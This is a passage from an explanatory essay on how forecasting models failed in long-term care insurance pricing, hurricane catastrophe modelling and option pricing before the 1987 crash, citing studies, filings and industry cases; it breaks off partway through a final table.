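Expected claim costs over all ages rose by about 54% between 2000 and 2014, which raises the premium by the same proportion. In the simple example above, the change in lapses adds 32% to the premium and the change in the return adds 25%. The change in death rates would raise the share of buyers alive at 85 from Trapnell's 52% to about 62%, so a fifth more people would reach the age of heavy claims. The revision for illness was the largest of the four after 2000. The lapse error looks small here because insurers had already made most of the correction by 2000, lowering the assumed rate from Trapnell's 10%.

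### Good results in the early years

An insurer that overestimates lapses does better than planned at first. In the example, an insurer that expects 5% of policyholders to drop their coverage each year but loses only 1% collects 19% more in premiums over the first ten years than it forecast, and pays no claims in that time. Its accounts look healthy unless the actuaries add to the reserve for the extra people who will claim later.

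Early claims can also be misleading. GAO reported that by August 2006 the insurance programme for US federal employees, which began in 2002, had paid only 44% of the claims per enrollee that its managers expected. GAO also warned that most claims were many years away. Despite the low early claims, Kiplinger's *Long-Term-Care Rate Hikes Loom* reported that some federal policyholders faced premium increases of up to 25% in the spring of 2010.

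Actuaries also had very little data on the ages that mattered most. Eaton estimates that they had 70 times as much claims experience at the oldest ages in 2014 as in 2000. Credibility weighting could not help much, because the group had almost no experience of its own and the average they had to rely on instead came from other products.

Each year of delay made the correction larger, because fewer premiums remained to make up the shortfall. The insurer that charged $1,239 when it needed $2,155 would have to raise the premium by 122% after five years, 226% after ten years, or 550% after fifteen. These figures assume that nobody drops their coverage in response. Aizawa and Ko found that insurers requested most increases when a policy type was between 6 and 14 years old.

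### Who leaves when the premium rises

When premiums rise, policyholders can pay the increase, accept smaller benefits for the old premium, or drop the policy. Those who expect to need care soon have the strongest reason to pay. This is adverse selection in who drops coverage, and an insurer that ignores it will request too small an increase.

In a simple example, an insurer has 100 policyholders. Eighty are healthy, with expected claims of 50 each, and 20 are frail, with expected claims of 300 each, so expected claims total 10,000. At a premium of 80 the insurer collects only 8,000, so it raises the premium by 25%, to 100, and expects 12 people to leave. If those 12 were a cross-section of the group, premiums and expected claims would both be 8,800 and the insurer would break even. But if all 12 are healthy, expected claims are 9,400, and the insurer would need to raise the premium by another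 7% to break even, which may drive out more healthy people.

The effect is weaker in real policies, because even a healthy policyholder who leaves gives up the reserve. At an advanced age, that reserve is often worth more than the claims the insurer avoids, so a departure can still save the insurer money, though less than its model predicted. Few people leave anyway. Genworth's chief executive said that a majority of its customers kept their policies and paid after a large increase, according to United Policyholders' *Premiums Rise for Long-Term Care Insurance*. Most would struggle to replace their coverage, because insurers rarely accept new customers over 75.

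The measured evidence is mixed. *Dynamic Inefficiencies in Insurance Markets* found that people who dropped their cover were of substantially lower risk than people who kept it and had looked identical when they bought. By contrast, *Why Do People Lapse Their Long-Term Care Insurance?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, found that people who lapsed were more likely to use care later, partly because of cognitive decline. Trapnell had predicted something like this in 1989, since people who are becoming frail may forget to pay their bills. Both results can be true if some people quit because they correctly guess that they are less likely to need care, and others quit by mistake. Neither result isolates the people who quit because of a premium increase. The case for adverse selection is stronger for them, because the increase forces a deliberate choice, but it rests more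 on actuaries' judgement than on published measurements.

Many insurers left the effect out of their calculations. *Many LTCI Companies Leave Antiselection Out of Rate Hike Analyses* (ThinkAdvisor, 2019) reported on a survey of 23 insurers and reinsurers by the actuarial firm Milliman. When testing their reserves, 70% of the insurers included future premium increases, but only 27% allowed for the poorer health of the policyholders who would stay. A panel of actuaries had warned in ThinkAdvisor (2016) that healthier customers would also be the ones to cut their benefits. The panel suggested phasing in such cuts over many years so that healthy people would gain less from choosing them.

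Actuaries increasingly model healthy and disabled policyholders separately. Schmitz, Dalton and colleagues, in *Long-term care first principles modeling*, describe three ways to find the lapse rate of the healthy. An insurer with good records counts all healthy people who left and subtracts those who died. If it does not know how many died, it subtracts an assumed number. If it has only a lapse rate for everyone, it projects the whole group forward and works out what rate among the healthy would produce that overall rate. The distinction matters more as a group ages. If 30 of 100 policyholders are receiving care and none of those 30 quits, an overall lapse rate of 1% means 1.4% among the healthy. An actuary who applied the 1% to everyone would wrongly remove from the forecast some disabled people who will stay and claim.

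### Penn Treaty, General Electric and Genworth

Penn Treaty, a Pennsylvania company, became one of the largest sellers of long-term care insurance and then failed. In the 1990s it sold policies with generous benefits that the Pennsylvania Supreme Court later described as "underpriced and poorly underwritten". The state insurance commissioner took control in 2009 and later asked a court to liquidate the company, but Judge Mary Hannah Leavitt refused in 2012. InvestmentNews' *Decision not to liquidate LTC insurer could leave policyholders up the creek* reports that about 85,000 of the 104,000 remaining policies dated from before 2002. Leavitt found that the commissioner had blocked the premium increases these older policies needed.

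By 2017 the necessary premium increases exceeded 300% on average, and the department said no state regulator would permit them. The court ordered liquidation on March 1, when 76,000 policyholders remained. State guaranty associations, which other insurers fund, took over the claims. Their national body, NOLHGA, expected this to cost nearly $3 billion. In most states the associations pay no more than $300,000 per person, according to SMP Resource Center's *Liquidation Options to Reduce Premium Increases* (2017).

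General Electric's finance arm had reinsured about 300,000 policies sold by other companies, meaning it took over the risk for a fee. It stopped taking new business in 2006. In 2017, after a run of bad claims, its actuaries rebuilt all their claim forecasts. In January 2018, GE's *Insurance Update* (2018) announced a pre-tax charge of $9.5 billion and about $15 billion of extra reserves over seven years. Those reserves came to roughly $50,000 per policy. Fox Business' *The Bad Bet That Insurers Can't Shake* (2018) reported that analysts at Evercore ISI had counted $10.5 billion of such charges across the industry in recent years.

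Genworth, which General Electric spun off in 2004, has survived by raising premiums. A senior vice-president told Kiplinger, "We priced these policies expecting to have a larger number of them lapse." Genworth says its premium increases and benefit cuts since 2012 were worth about $34.5 billion in present value by the end of 2025. Approved premium increases averaged 38% in 2025, yet the division that holds its old long-term care, life and annuity policies lost $317 million that year, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Genworth Financial taking the offensive after years of LTCi rate struggles* reports. In mid-2026 the company expected that year's approvals to add about $1 billion more.

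A filing in Maine by Genworth (2025) shows the limits of raising premiums late. The company asked for increases of up to 233% on one type of policy, sold between 2003 and 2011. On an older type, sold from 1995 to 2004 and still held by only about 150 people in the state, it expected lifetime claims of 141% of premiums, and an increase of 22% to 25% would have left that ratio at 141%. The Maine Bureau of Insurance reduced many of the requests and made Genworth spread any increase above 25% over two or three years. Other regulators have cut requests more deeply. In January 2026 the Maryland Insurance Administration allowed Continental Casualty an increase of 32.25% on policies for which it had asked for 212.3% (*Long-Term Care Approved Rates for 2026*, 2026).

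### Interest rates, regulators and the lapse data

Interest rates fell too late to explain the original mistake, though insurers partly defend themselves by pointing to them. After the 2008 financial crisis, rates fell to their lowest level in 60 years, which few forecasters expected and which hurt everyone who had promised benefits decades ahead. But by 2007 insurers had already cut their lapse assumption from 2.8% to 1.1%, while cutting their assumed return on new policies only from 6.4% to 5.9%. Penn Treaty's troubles also began before the crisis.

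The complaint about regulators is stronger. The American Academy of Actuaries argues that delaying a premium increase makes the eventual one larger, and the example above supports this. But regulators also had reasons to resist increases. GAO notes that the old rule, a minimum loss ratio of 60%, stopped insurers from charging too much but not too little. Trapnell reported that some consultants advised "optimistic assumptions" because insurers could raise premiums later, and that some companies counted on increases to make people drop their policies. A model law of 2000 required actuaries to certify that premiums would suffice even in moderately bad conditions. Aizawa and Ko found that, on the average filing, regulators granted about 55% of the requested increase for policies sold under the new rules, compared with 75% for those sold under the old ones. The number of insurers selling new policies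 has also fallen from over 100 to about a dozen.

In 1993 GAO found that regulators in three states rarely asked for lapse data, and that forecasts of first-year lapses were almost always too high. That should have been a warning, because overestimating lapses costs insurers money. But only two of the five insurers could supply more than two years of results, and nobody could yet have observed a 1% lapse rate in a policy's fifteenth year. The evidence suggests that insurers knew they were guessing and which error would hurt them, yet set premiums as if they had a reliable estimate, but it doesn't show that they ignored the lapse data.

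Actuaries found it hard to allow for that uncertainty even in hindsight. Eaton's project estimated that a careful actuary in 2000 would have seen a 40% chance of a later premium increase, averaging 34%. The underlying model let the true lapse rate vary around the assumed 2.8% with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. By 2014 insurers were assuming 0.7%, more than five standard deviations lower.

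## Hurricane losses: private catastrophe models and their record since 1992

An insurer of houses on a hurricane coast may have even less data to go on than long-term care insurers had for people in their eighties, because it can go for decades without a large storm and then lose more in one day than it earned in all that time. Other insurers' claims hardly help, since a quiet period is quiet for all of them. Insurers therefore use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of years of storms and estimate the losses from each. The people who insure, finance and live in coastal houses respond to these forecasts.

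### From simulated storms to a price

Modellers first use the historical record to estimate how often hurricanes reach each stretch of coast and how their strength, size and speed vary. A program then generates simulated storms with the same variety. *Uncertainty in catastrophe modeling* (Curry, 2011) explains that the program simulates each storm's intensity at each location and estimates the damage to the properties there. A damage curve, which differs by type of building, converts the wind speed at a house into the share of the building's value that the owner loses.

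The program then applies the terms of each policy. Suppose a 120 mph gust hits two houses, each insured for $300,000 with a 2% deductible, or $6,000. The curve gives 10% damage for the older house and 3% for the newer one. The repairs cost $30,000 and $9,000, and the insurer pays $24,000 and $3,000. If the newer house suffered 4% damage instead, the insurer would pay $6,000, twice what the model predicted.

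Adding up these payments gives a total for each simulated year. Here are invented results for one insurer over 1,000 simulated years:

| Loss in the year | Number of years | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 100% |
| $10 million | 100 | 15% |
| $50 million | 40 | 5% |
| $200 million | 6 | 1% |
| $500 million | 3 | 0.4% |
| $1 billion | 1 | 0.1% |

The average annual loss is the sum of all the losses divided by 1,000, or $6.7 million. The insurer has to recover this amount, plus a loading, from its customers. The 1-in-100-year loss, here $200 million, is the amount that losses reach or exceed in 1% of years. It helps the insurer decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance to buy. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one loss that large is 26%.

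The ten worst years account for 55% of the average annual loss. An insurer that set its prices from its last 20 years of claims would have an 82% chance of having seen no year that bad. In that case, its claims would have averaged about $3 million a year, less than half the true average.

### Hurricane Andrew

When Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida in August 1992, the state had not had a major hurricane landfall for about two decades, and insurers had come to believe that a hurricane could cost them at most $7 billion, according to Insurance & Technology. Their losses from Hurricane Hugo, which hit Charleston in 1989, had encouraged this belief because they came to only $4 billion. One broker recalls in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that reinsurers knew the total value insured in each state but little about where the houses were.

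Karen Clark had built the first catastrophe model and founded AIR Worldwide to sell it before Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992. Clark told Johnson (2017), in *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*, that the company had only about 30 clients at the time. Within hours of landfall, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma recount that the industry was sceptical of this figure. The final total was $15.5 billion. Andrew was a good test of how well the model estimated damage from a known storm, but not of its estimates of how often such storms occur.

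At least 11 insurers failed. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) adds that the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, counts at least 16 over 1992 and 1993. The failures left nearly 25,000 claims worth $500 million unpaid, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). Many surviving insurers tried to leave Florida. The state's insurance commissioner at the time recalls in PropertyCasualty360 (2012) that within a month Allstate was planning not to renew more than 800,000 policies.

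Reinsurers then adopted the models widely, and insurers followed. New Bermuda reinsurers specialising in hurricanes and earthquakes used the models to decide which risks to take. Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997) put the world market at about $6 billion of premiums a year for $50 billion of cover. The leading modellers were AIR (now part of Verisk), Risk Management Solutions (RMS, now part of Moody's) and EQECAT (later bought by CoreLogic, now Cotality).

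Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* gives the models too much credit for the absence of insurer insolvencies in 2011, when natural disasters cost insurers $110 billion. The losses were spread over several countries and many companies, and New Zealand's government had to rescue a large home insurer, AMI, after the Christchurch earthquakes. The stronger evidence for the models is that insurers before Andrew did not know how much they could lose, and any model that made them list the houses they insured would have improved on that.

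### The near-term forecasts for 2006 to 2010

Hurricanes cost insurers more than $80 billion in 2004 and 2005, according to Clark (2009). The North Atlantic had been warmer than average since 1995, and insurers pressed the modellers to say whether the average hurricane rate since 1900 still described the risk. In 2006 all three firms released "near-term" models with higher rates for the next five years.

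After consulting a panel of climate scientists, RMS announced in March 2006 that expected losses would be 40% higher in Florida and along the Gulf Coast (Insurance Journal, *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent*, 2006). It recommended the new rates for all standard uses. EQECAT raised its national figure by 35% to 37%. AIR raised its own by 40% but told clients that its long-term model was still the most credible. In 2007 AIR stopped forecasting sea temperatures and instead offered a model of a typical warm-ocean year, which put losses 16% above average.

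Clark, who by then ran a rival firm, Karen Clark & Company, reviewed the forecasts three times. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* gives the final result, which assumes a long-term average loss of $10 billion a year:

| Forecast | US insured hurricane losses, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|
| Long-term average | $50.0 billion |
| AIR | $60.4 billion |
| RMS | $67.2 billion |
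| EQECAT | $68.2 billion |
| Actual losses | $15.2 billion |

The near-term forecasts were four to four and a half times too high. The older method, the long-term average, was also more than three times too high, so between 66% and 77% of each firm's error came from an unusually quiet period that neither method predicted.

The modellers replied that five years is too short a test, because any five-year period is a single sample from a broad distribution (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (Pielke, 2009) supports their point. It adjusted past storms for growth in property and found that average annual damage was $11.3 billion, but the median was only $1.2 billion. A perfectly accurate estimate of the average would therefore look much too high in most years.

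A second reply, from EQECAT's David Smith in PropertyCasualty360 (2011), was weaker. He pointed out that losses averaged only $3 billion a year counting from 2006 but $15 billion counting from 2004, while the three models gave $12 billion to $13 billion. But the firms had raised their rates because of the 2004 and 2005 losses, so including those years would test the forecast partly on the data that produced it.

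Landfall counts are a steadier measure than losses because one expensive storm cannot dominate them. Pielke reports that RMS forecast 2.1 hurricane landfalls a year, or 10.5 over the five years from 2006 to 2010. There were four, with none in 2006, 2009 or 2010. If landfalls follow a Poisson distribution, which fits the historical record well, four or fewer would occur about 2% of the time at RMS's rate and 7% of the time at the long-term rate of 1.7. Exactly four landfalls would be about three times as likely at the long-term rate as at RMS's. This is real but not overwhelming evidence against the forecast, and distinguishing the two rates reliably would take about 70 seasons.

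Pielke reached a similar conclusion. RMS scientists had published 20 methods of predicting hurricane landfalls, with forecasts ranging from 8% below the historical average to 43% above it. At least one method was almost certain to predict the next five years more accurately than the historical average, and nobody would know whether it had done so by luck. To show how easily a method can fit the past, Pielke found that hurricane damage is correlated with the number of goals in England's FA Cup final. Years with three or more goals averaged 1.8 landfalls, and other years averaged 1.3.

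### A lower forecast and a busy five years

RMS continued to publish five-year forecasts but replaced the panel with an average of 13 statistical models, weighted by how well each would have predicted past periods (RMS 2017). Some of the models assume that the Atlantic switches between active and quiet phases lasting decades, while others link hurricanes to sea temperature. After four quiet seasons, the first group, which had scored better on past data, indicated that a quiet phase had begun. The forecast for 2017 to 2021 was therefore the first to fall below the long-term rate, by 1% for all hurricanes and 6% for major ones.

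Harvey and Irma struck the US in 2017, the first of those years. RMS's *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2018) said the forecast would not change, because one season might be an anomaly and because warm seas still made very large losses more likely than average. Over the five years, 15 hurricanes struck the US mainland, six of them in 2020. At RMS's rate, about eight and a half would have been expected, and the chance of 15 or more was about 3%.

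RMS's forecasts followed recent seasons, with too many storms after two bad years and too few after four quiet ones. The long-term average did better than RMS after the bad years and about as badly after the quiet ones. By 2021 RMS had raised its rates again in every region, according to its *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* (2021).

The National Hurricane Center's *Number of hurricanes by Saffir-Simpson Category to strike the mainland U.S* lists 213 strikes from 1901 to 2024, or 1.7 a year. From 2006 to 2025 there were 32, or 1.6 a year. The 2025 season was the first in a decade without a strike, but *US Hurricanes 2025 in Review* (Pielke, 2025) notes that Hurricane Melissa did about $10 billion of damage in Jamaica and its neighbours.

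The forecasts fail partly because warm water produces more hurricanes without reliably bringing them ashore. AIR Worldwide's *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk* attributes less than 1% of the variation in US landfalls to Atlantic temperatures and about 80% of the variation in storm tracks to winds that nobody can predict more than a few days ahead. AIR had a commercial interest in criticising its rivals' method, but RMS accepted the point about winds, according to Canadian Underwriter's *RMS fires back at report criticizing near-term hurricane models* (2011). RMS still argued that warmer seas make hurricanes more frequent and more intense in the longer run.

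Public forecasts of hurricane activity and US insured losses are also freely available. In *Skilful predictions of multi-year US hurricane insured losses by decadal prediction systems*, Lockwood, Dunstone and colleagues derive five-year forecasts from climate models' predictions of Atlantic temperature, and report a correlation above 0.7 with actual hurricane activity. If the forecasts are as good as that correlation suggests, Pielke was too pessimistic, but a correlation with hurricane activity is weaker evidence of skill in predicting landfalls.

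### Florida's public model

Florida's legislature set up a commission in 1995 to review hurricane models, and home insurers may use a model to support a request for higher prices only if the commission has accepted it. Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) sets out the standards, which include an on-site review by a team of specialists. RMS submitted its near-term model in 2006 and later withdrew it, and by mid-2009 the commission had not accepted any near-term model.

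Florida also paid for a model of its own, which Florida International University's *Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* describes as a check on the private ones. *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* lets home insurers use the model and see all its assumptions for a fee that covers reasonable costs. More than thirty companies in the industry have used it since 2009, according to Florida International University's *The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* (2025).

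In the public model's trial run, officials compared it with private models on Hurricane Wilma, which hit Florida in 2005. According to Insurance Journal (2006), the public model estimated $7 billion of losses, the actual figure was $6.9 billion, and private estimates ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. The midpoint of the private range was also $7 billion. The comparison is weak evidence that the public model is more accurate, because it covers only one storm and the state chose and announced it after it knew the result.

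More recent comparisons show how the models differ but not which is right. The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model's *Frequently Asked Questions* ranks six models by their estimates of Florida losses in 2025. From highest to lowest, they are Karen Clark & Company's, Verisk's, the public model, Moody's, Impact Forecasting's and CoreLogic's. Dusseau (2026) cites an earlier comparison of five hurricane models whose 95% confidence range ran from $33 billion to $192 billion. If the models can disagree by a factor of nearly six, a government model in the middle may be a useful check on the others, but its estimate is not necessarily correct.

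*The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017) argues that modellers have to choose among conflicting scientific theories of hurricane risk, and that their choices reflect the outcomes they prefer. The near-term episode partly fits this account, since many insurers gained from higher prices. But AIR had the same clients and dropped its forecast after a year.

### Government flood insurance

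Standard home policies in the US exclude floods, and most flood cover comes from a federal programme. For decades it set prices mainly by map zone and building elevation. In October 2021 it began pricing each property separately, using several catastrophe models, some of them private. Its prices are therefore not an independent public benchmark for the private models.

The programme has lost money by charging premiums below cost. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt to the Treasury, which left more than $20 billion outstanding. The new method raised many estimates of risk, but the law limits most premium increases to 18% a year. At that rate, a homeowner who pays $1,000 and should pay $4,000 would take nine years to reach the full premium.

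Flood models disagree even more than hurricane models, because a few inches of ground height can determine whether a house floods. Dusseau cites a comparison of eight global models in China whose estimates of the flooded area varied by up to a factor of four. One private model, however, agreed closely with past flood losses in the United Kingdom. The Florida commission accepted its first three flood models, one of them public, in November 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2024), weeks after Hurricanes Helene and Milton had led to more than 80,000 flood claims.

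### How people respond to the models

An insurer can choose the model that suits its purpose. An accepted model that predicts high losses helps it get a regulator to approve higher prices, while one that predicts low losses helps it convince a rating agency that it has enough capital. An insurer could use the 2025 ranking to choose this way, but the ranking doesn't show how many do.

Reinsurers and investors use the same few models. Investors in a catastrophe bond receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Jamaica, for example, collected the full $150 million from such a bond after Hurricane Melissa. Investors judge the price of these bonds largely by a modelling firm's estimate of the expected loss. An error they all share creates no winner's curse, but an estimate that is too low hurts all the investors in the same storm, much as investors with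 similar positions lose together.

An overestimate of hurricane losses can last for years because it makes money for reinsurers. Those who based their prices on RMS's higher hurricane rates from 2006 to 2010 collected extra premiums and paid few claims. A rival with a lower estimate could have undercut them, but it would have had to trust its own model over those of the leading firms soon after the two worst seasons on record.

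Consumer groups accused the modellers of serving insurers. Resilience Alliance's *Hurricanes, Risk Models, and Insurance* quotes their complaint that after Andrew they had been promised stable prices, because the new models used a very long record instead of recent weather. The modellers went back on this with the near-term models.

Politicians resisted too. In 1999 Florida's regulators used an average of several models to approve a 96% increase for the state's windstorm insurer, which covered houses that private companies refused. In 2002 the legislature merged it into a new state company, Citizens, and in 2007 it froze Citizens' prices. If owners pay less for insurance than the expected cost of damage, building on the coast looks cheaper than it is, and each new house adds to the loss from the next storm. Pielke found no trend in damage since 1900 after adjusting for inflation, population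 and wealth, so the rise in unadjusted costs comes mainly from the growth in property. It is harder to establish how much of that growth is due to cheap insurance, because people also move to Florida for jobs and the weather.

Forecasts of high losses can also reduce those losses, by raising premiums and so giving owners a reason to strengthen their houses. The public model's website gives the median premium in 2023 for a $300,000 masonry house in Miami built in 1990 as $21,000, or $10,078 if the owner had strengthened it against wind. A saving of nearly $11,000 a year would soon cover the cost of shutters or a stronger roof, and the house would then suffer less damage in the next storm.

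### Wildfire models and the Los Angeles fires

For years, California did not let insurers use catastrophe models to price wildfire risk. Insurers had to use an average of at least 20 years of past losses, the kind of estimate that had failed in Florida in 1992. As fires grew more expensive, several large insurers stopped selling new home policies in the state. In December 2024 the insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, agreed to allow models that the state had reviewed if insurers who used them sold more policies in areas at high risk of fire. The first models, from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company, passed review in the summer of 2025.

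The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 tested the modellers' estimates of damage. Within weeks, Moody's put insured losses at $20 billion to $30 billion, Karen Clark & Company at $28 billion, Verisk at $28 billion to $35 billion and CoreLogic at $35 billion to $45 billion. Munich Re and Swiss Re, the two largest reinsurers, later estimated about $40 billion. Only CoreLogic's range included that figure. The other three estimates, using the midpoint where a firm gave a range, were 21% to 38% below it.

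These estimates were for fires whose locations were already known, so they did not involve the harder problem of predicting how often such fires happen. Part of the shortfall may have come from smoke damage and from the higher cost of rebuilding when thousands of owners need builders at once. If the damage curves were also too low, the error would also affect the prices that California now permits. Unlike an average of past claims, these prices differ from house to house, so an insurer whose model underestimated the risk on one hillside could end up insuring most of the houses there.

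## Option pricing and portfolio insurance, 1973 to 1987

Insurers' models mostly change who buys their policies, but the option-pricing formula that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published in 1973 changed prices. As traders in Chicago used it, option prices moved closer to those it predicted. Investment managers then used the same mathematics to protect share portfolios, and their selling added to the 1987 crash, which was practically impossible under the formula's assumptions.

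### Copying an option

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a certain date. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike. The holder of a call with a strike of $100 gains $10 if the share ends at $110. If the share ends below $100, the holder loses only what the option cost.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 in a month, and that borrowing is free. A call option to buy the share for $100 in a month will pay $10 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. Someone who buys half a share for $50, borrowing $45 of the money, will have the same amount after repaying the loan, $10 if the price rises ($55 − $45) and nothing if it falls ($45 − $45). The half share takes $5 of the buyer's own money, so the call should also cost $5, whatever the probability of a rise. If it cost more, traders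 could sell the call, buy the half share with the same loan and keep the difference without risk.

Real prices take many small steps, so the copying portfolio needs constant adjustment. The number of shares it holds per option is called delta, which is 0.5 in the example. Black, Scholes and Merton assumed that trading costs nothing and that share prices follow a random walk without sudden jumps. The price of a call is then

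C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. S is the share price, K the strike, r the riskless interest rate, T the time left in years and N(x) the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. N(d₁) is delta, and the second term is the loan.

Traders can observe every input except σ, the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the share's yearly return. For a one-year call with S and K both at $100 and an interest rate of 5%, the formula gives $10.45 if the volatility is 20% and $14.23 if it is 30%. Traders also use the formula in reverse, to infer the volatility from an option's price. If the call sells for $14.23, its implied volatility is 30%. Because volatility is a property of the share, all options on one share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strikes. MacKenzie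 and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, describe how implied volatility let traders compare hundreds of options on a single scale, and how traders came to speak of buying and selling volatility.

### Chicago prices move towards the formula

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on April 26, 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader who had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices, found that actual prices were 30% to 40% higher than the theoretical ones. He phoned Scholes and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked their work and stood by it, and Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell overpriced options. In *An Equation and Its Worlds*, MacKenzie (2003) cites Scholes's student Dan Galai, who found that early Chicago prices fitted the formula even less well than prices in New York's older, informal market.

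The gap had become very small by the late 1970s. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding two options on the same share that had different implied volatilities. The trader would buy the option with the lower implied volatility and sell the other, which pushed the two volatilities together. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that the formula succeeded because traders used it in this way and because markets came to resemble its assumptions, not because it had discovered an existing pattern of prices. One assumption was that traders could buy shares entirely with borrowed money, which US rules prohibited. Regulators exempted options market makers, the professionals who quote prices to other traders, as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the formula's delta.

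MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, argues that the formula's authority alone cannot explain its success. If an algebra mistake had doubled the formula's prices, people who traded on it would have steadily lost money and stopped using it.

The best measurements come from the economist Mark Rubinstein. He took two options on the same share with the same expiry date but different strikes, and found the volatility that made the larger of the formula's two pricing errors as small as possible. No choice of volatility can remove the error that remains. His *Implied Binomial Trees* (1994) reports that this error was about 2% for options on 30 large companies in 1976–1978. For options on the S&P 500 share index in 1986, it was under 1%, even for a pair with strikes 9% below and 9% above the index.

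These errors are very small, but traders who followed the formula had helped to set the prices. The errors therefore show how well the formula worked while many people traded on it, not what would happen if they stopped.

### Cheaper trading as an alternative explanation

Before 1973, brokers sold options to the public on individually negotiated terms and faced little competition. The new exchange listed standard contracts, and professionals competed to buy and sell them. Prices might therefore have fallen towards the formula's values even if nobody had used it.

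*Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) compares options from the 1870s with modern ones. For a share with an actual volatility of 30%, the typical implied volatility was 54% in the 1870s and 36% in 2001–2004. To find out when the change happened, Mixon followed options on McDonald's shares from 1971 to 1990. Implied volatility exceeded actual volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points before the exchange opened and 1.2 points afterwards. Most of the fall came when the exchange opened, and there was no clear break when Texas Instruments later advertised a calculator that could compute the formula. Mixon also found that traders had hedged long before the formula existed. In 1902 the Wall Street Journal reported that London dealers who sold a call immediately bought half the shares, as in the example above.

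This is good evidence that competition lowered the general level of option prices, but it covers only one company's shares, and Gladstein's account of the first day suggests that prices fell more slowly. Mixon also accepts that use of the formula had some effect. Competition is a weaker explanation for why implied volatilities became nearly equal across strikes. They varied with the strike in the 1870s and have varied again since 1987, although trading is now far cheaper than in 1976. Implied volatilities seem to have become nearly equal only when trading was cheap and traders trusted the formula.

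### Selling as prices fall

An investor who owns shares can limit losses by buying puts, but puts are expensive. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could copy a put by trading in the way the formula's derivation describes. Leland and Rubinstein helped found a firm that sold this service as portfolio insurance, and other firms followed. As share prices rose in the 1980s, many pension funds and other institutions bought it to protect their gains. Most portfolio insurers sold S&P 500 futures, contracts that make money for the seller when the index falls, because this was cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares.

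Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and wants to copy a one-year put with a strike of $90 million. Assume volatility is 20%, and ignore interest, dividends and trading costs. At the start, N(d₁) is 0.735, so the fund sells enough futures to leave $73.5 million exposed to the market. If share prices then fall 10% in a day, this exposure shrinks to $66.1 million. But N(d₁) is now 0.54, so the exposure should be 0.54 × $90 million, or $48.6 million, and the fund must sell another $17.5 million of futures. If the put had three months left instead of a year, the fund would have to sell $31 million after the same fall.

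The calculation assumes that the fund can sell at every price on the way down. If prices fell 20% in a single jump, the copied put would cover about $4 million less of the fund's loss than a real one. The calculation also assumes that the fund's own selling does not move the price, which is reasonable for one fund but not if many funds are selling at once.

Buying real puts would not have removed this problem, because a dealer who sells puts and hedges them must also sell as prices fall. However, heavy demand would have raised the price of puts, which would have shown everyone that many investors were planning to sell, as portfolio insurance did not.

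### October 19, 1987

By the usual estimates, portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in the autumn of 1987. If all of it had followed the terms in the example, a 10% fall would have required sales of $10 billion to $16 billion. The S&P 500 fell about 10% between Wednesday, October 14, and Friday, October 16, and portfolio insurers had not finished the required selling by the weekend.

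On Monday, October 19, 1987, the S&P 500 fell 20% and its futures fell 29%. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, roughly a fifth of the contracts traded, and about $2 billion of shares, roughly a tenth of the day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange. They could not sell everything their calculations required. According to MacKenzie and Bamford, the futures trader at Leland's firm said that trying to would make prices "go to zero". That night, buyers of S&P 500 futures owed sellers about twenty times the normal amount. MacKenzie writes that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange could open the next morning only because a bank guaranteed the last $400 million with three minutes to spare.

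MacKenzie cites a calculation that the fall in futures would have had a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰ if prices had followed the formula's random walk. He calls it counterperformativity when using a model makes the world less like it. This is performative prediction in which the feedback makes the forecast less accurate, and here portfolio insurers are the suspected cause.

Investigators disagreed about how much portfolio insurers contributed to the 1987 crash. A government inquiry chaired by Nicholas Brady, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), concluded that portfolio insurance made the crash worse both directly and indirectly (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The insurers' selling could do indirect harm because other investors could not tell whether the sellers were reacting to bad news or following a formula, and because traders who knew about the formula had a reason to sell first.

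However, the insurers' sales came to only about 0.2% of the value of all US shares, and other investors did most of the day's selling. Share prices also fell at least as far that month in Britain and Australia, where portfolio insurance was rare. The gap between futures and share prices is weaker evidence of the insurers' influence than it looks. The *Final Report* (1988) of a committee appointed by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which had an interest in defending futures, attributed much of the apparent gap at the openings to delays in trading and reporting shares.

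Portfolio insurance therefore explains the speed of the fall better than its cause. Portfolio insurers sold large amounts in a few hours whatever the price, while buyers were scarce. Something else had to start the decline, and the falls in foreign markets suggest that a large fall was possible without portfolio insurance.

### The smile

Option prices never returned to the pattern of 1986. Rubinstein measured the formula's smallest possible error each year for S&P 500 calls with strikes 9% below and 9% above the index:

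| Year | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
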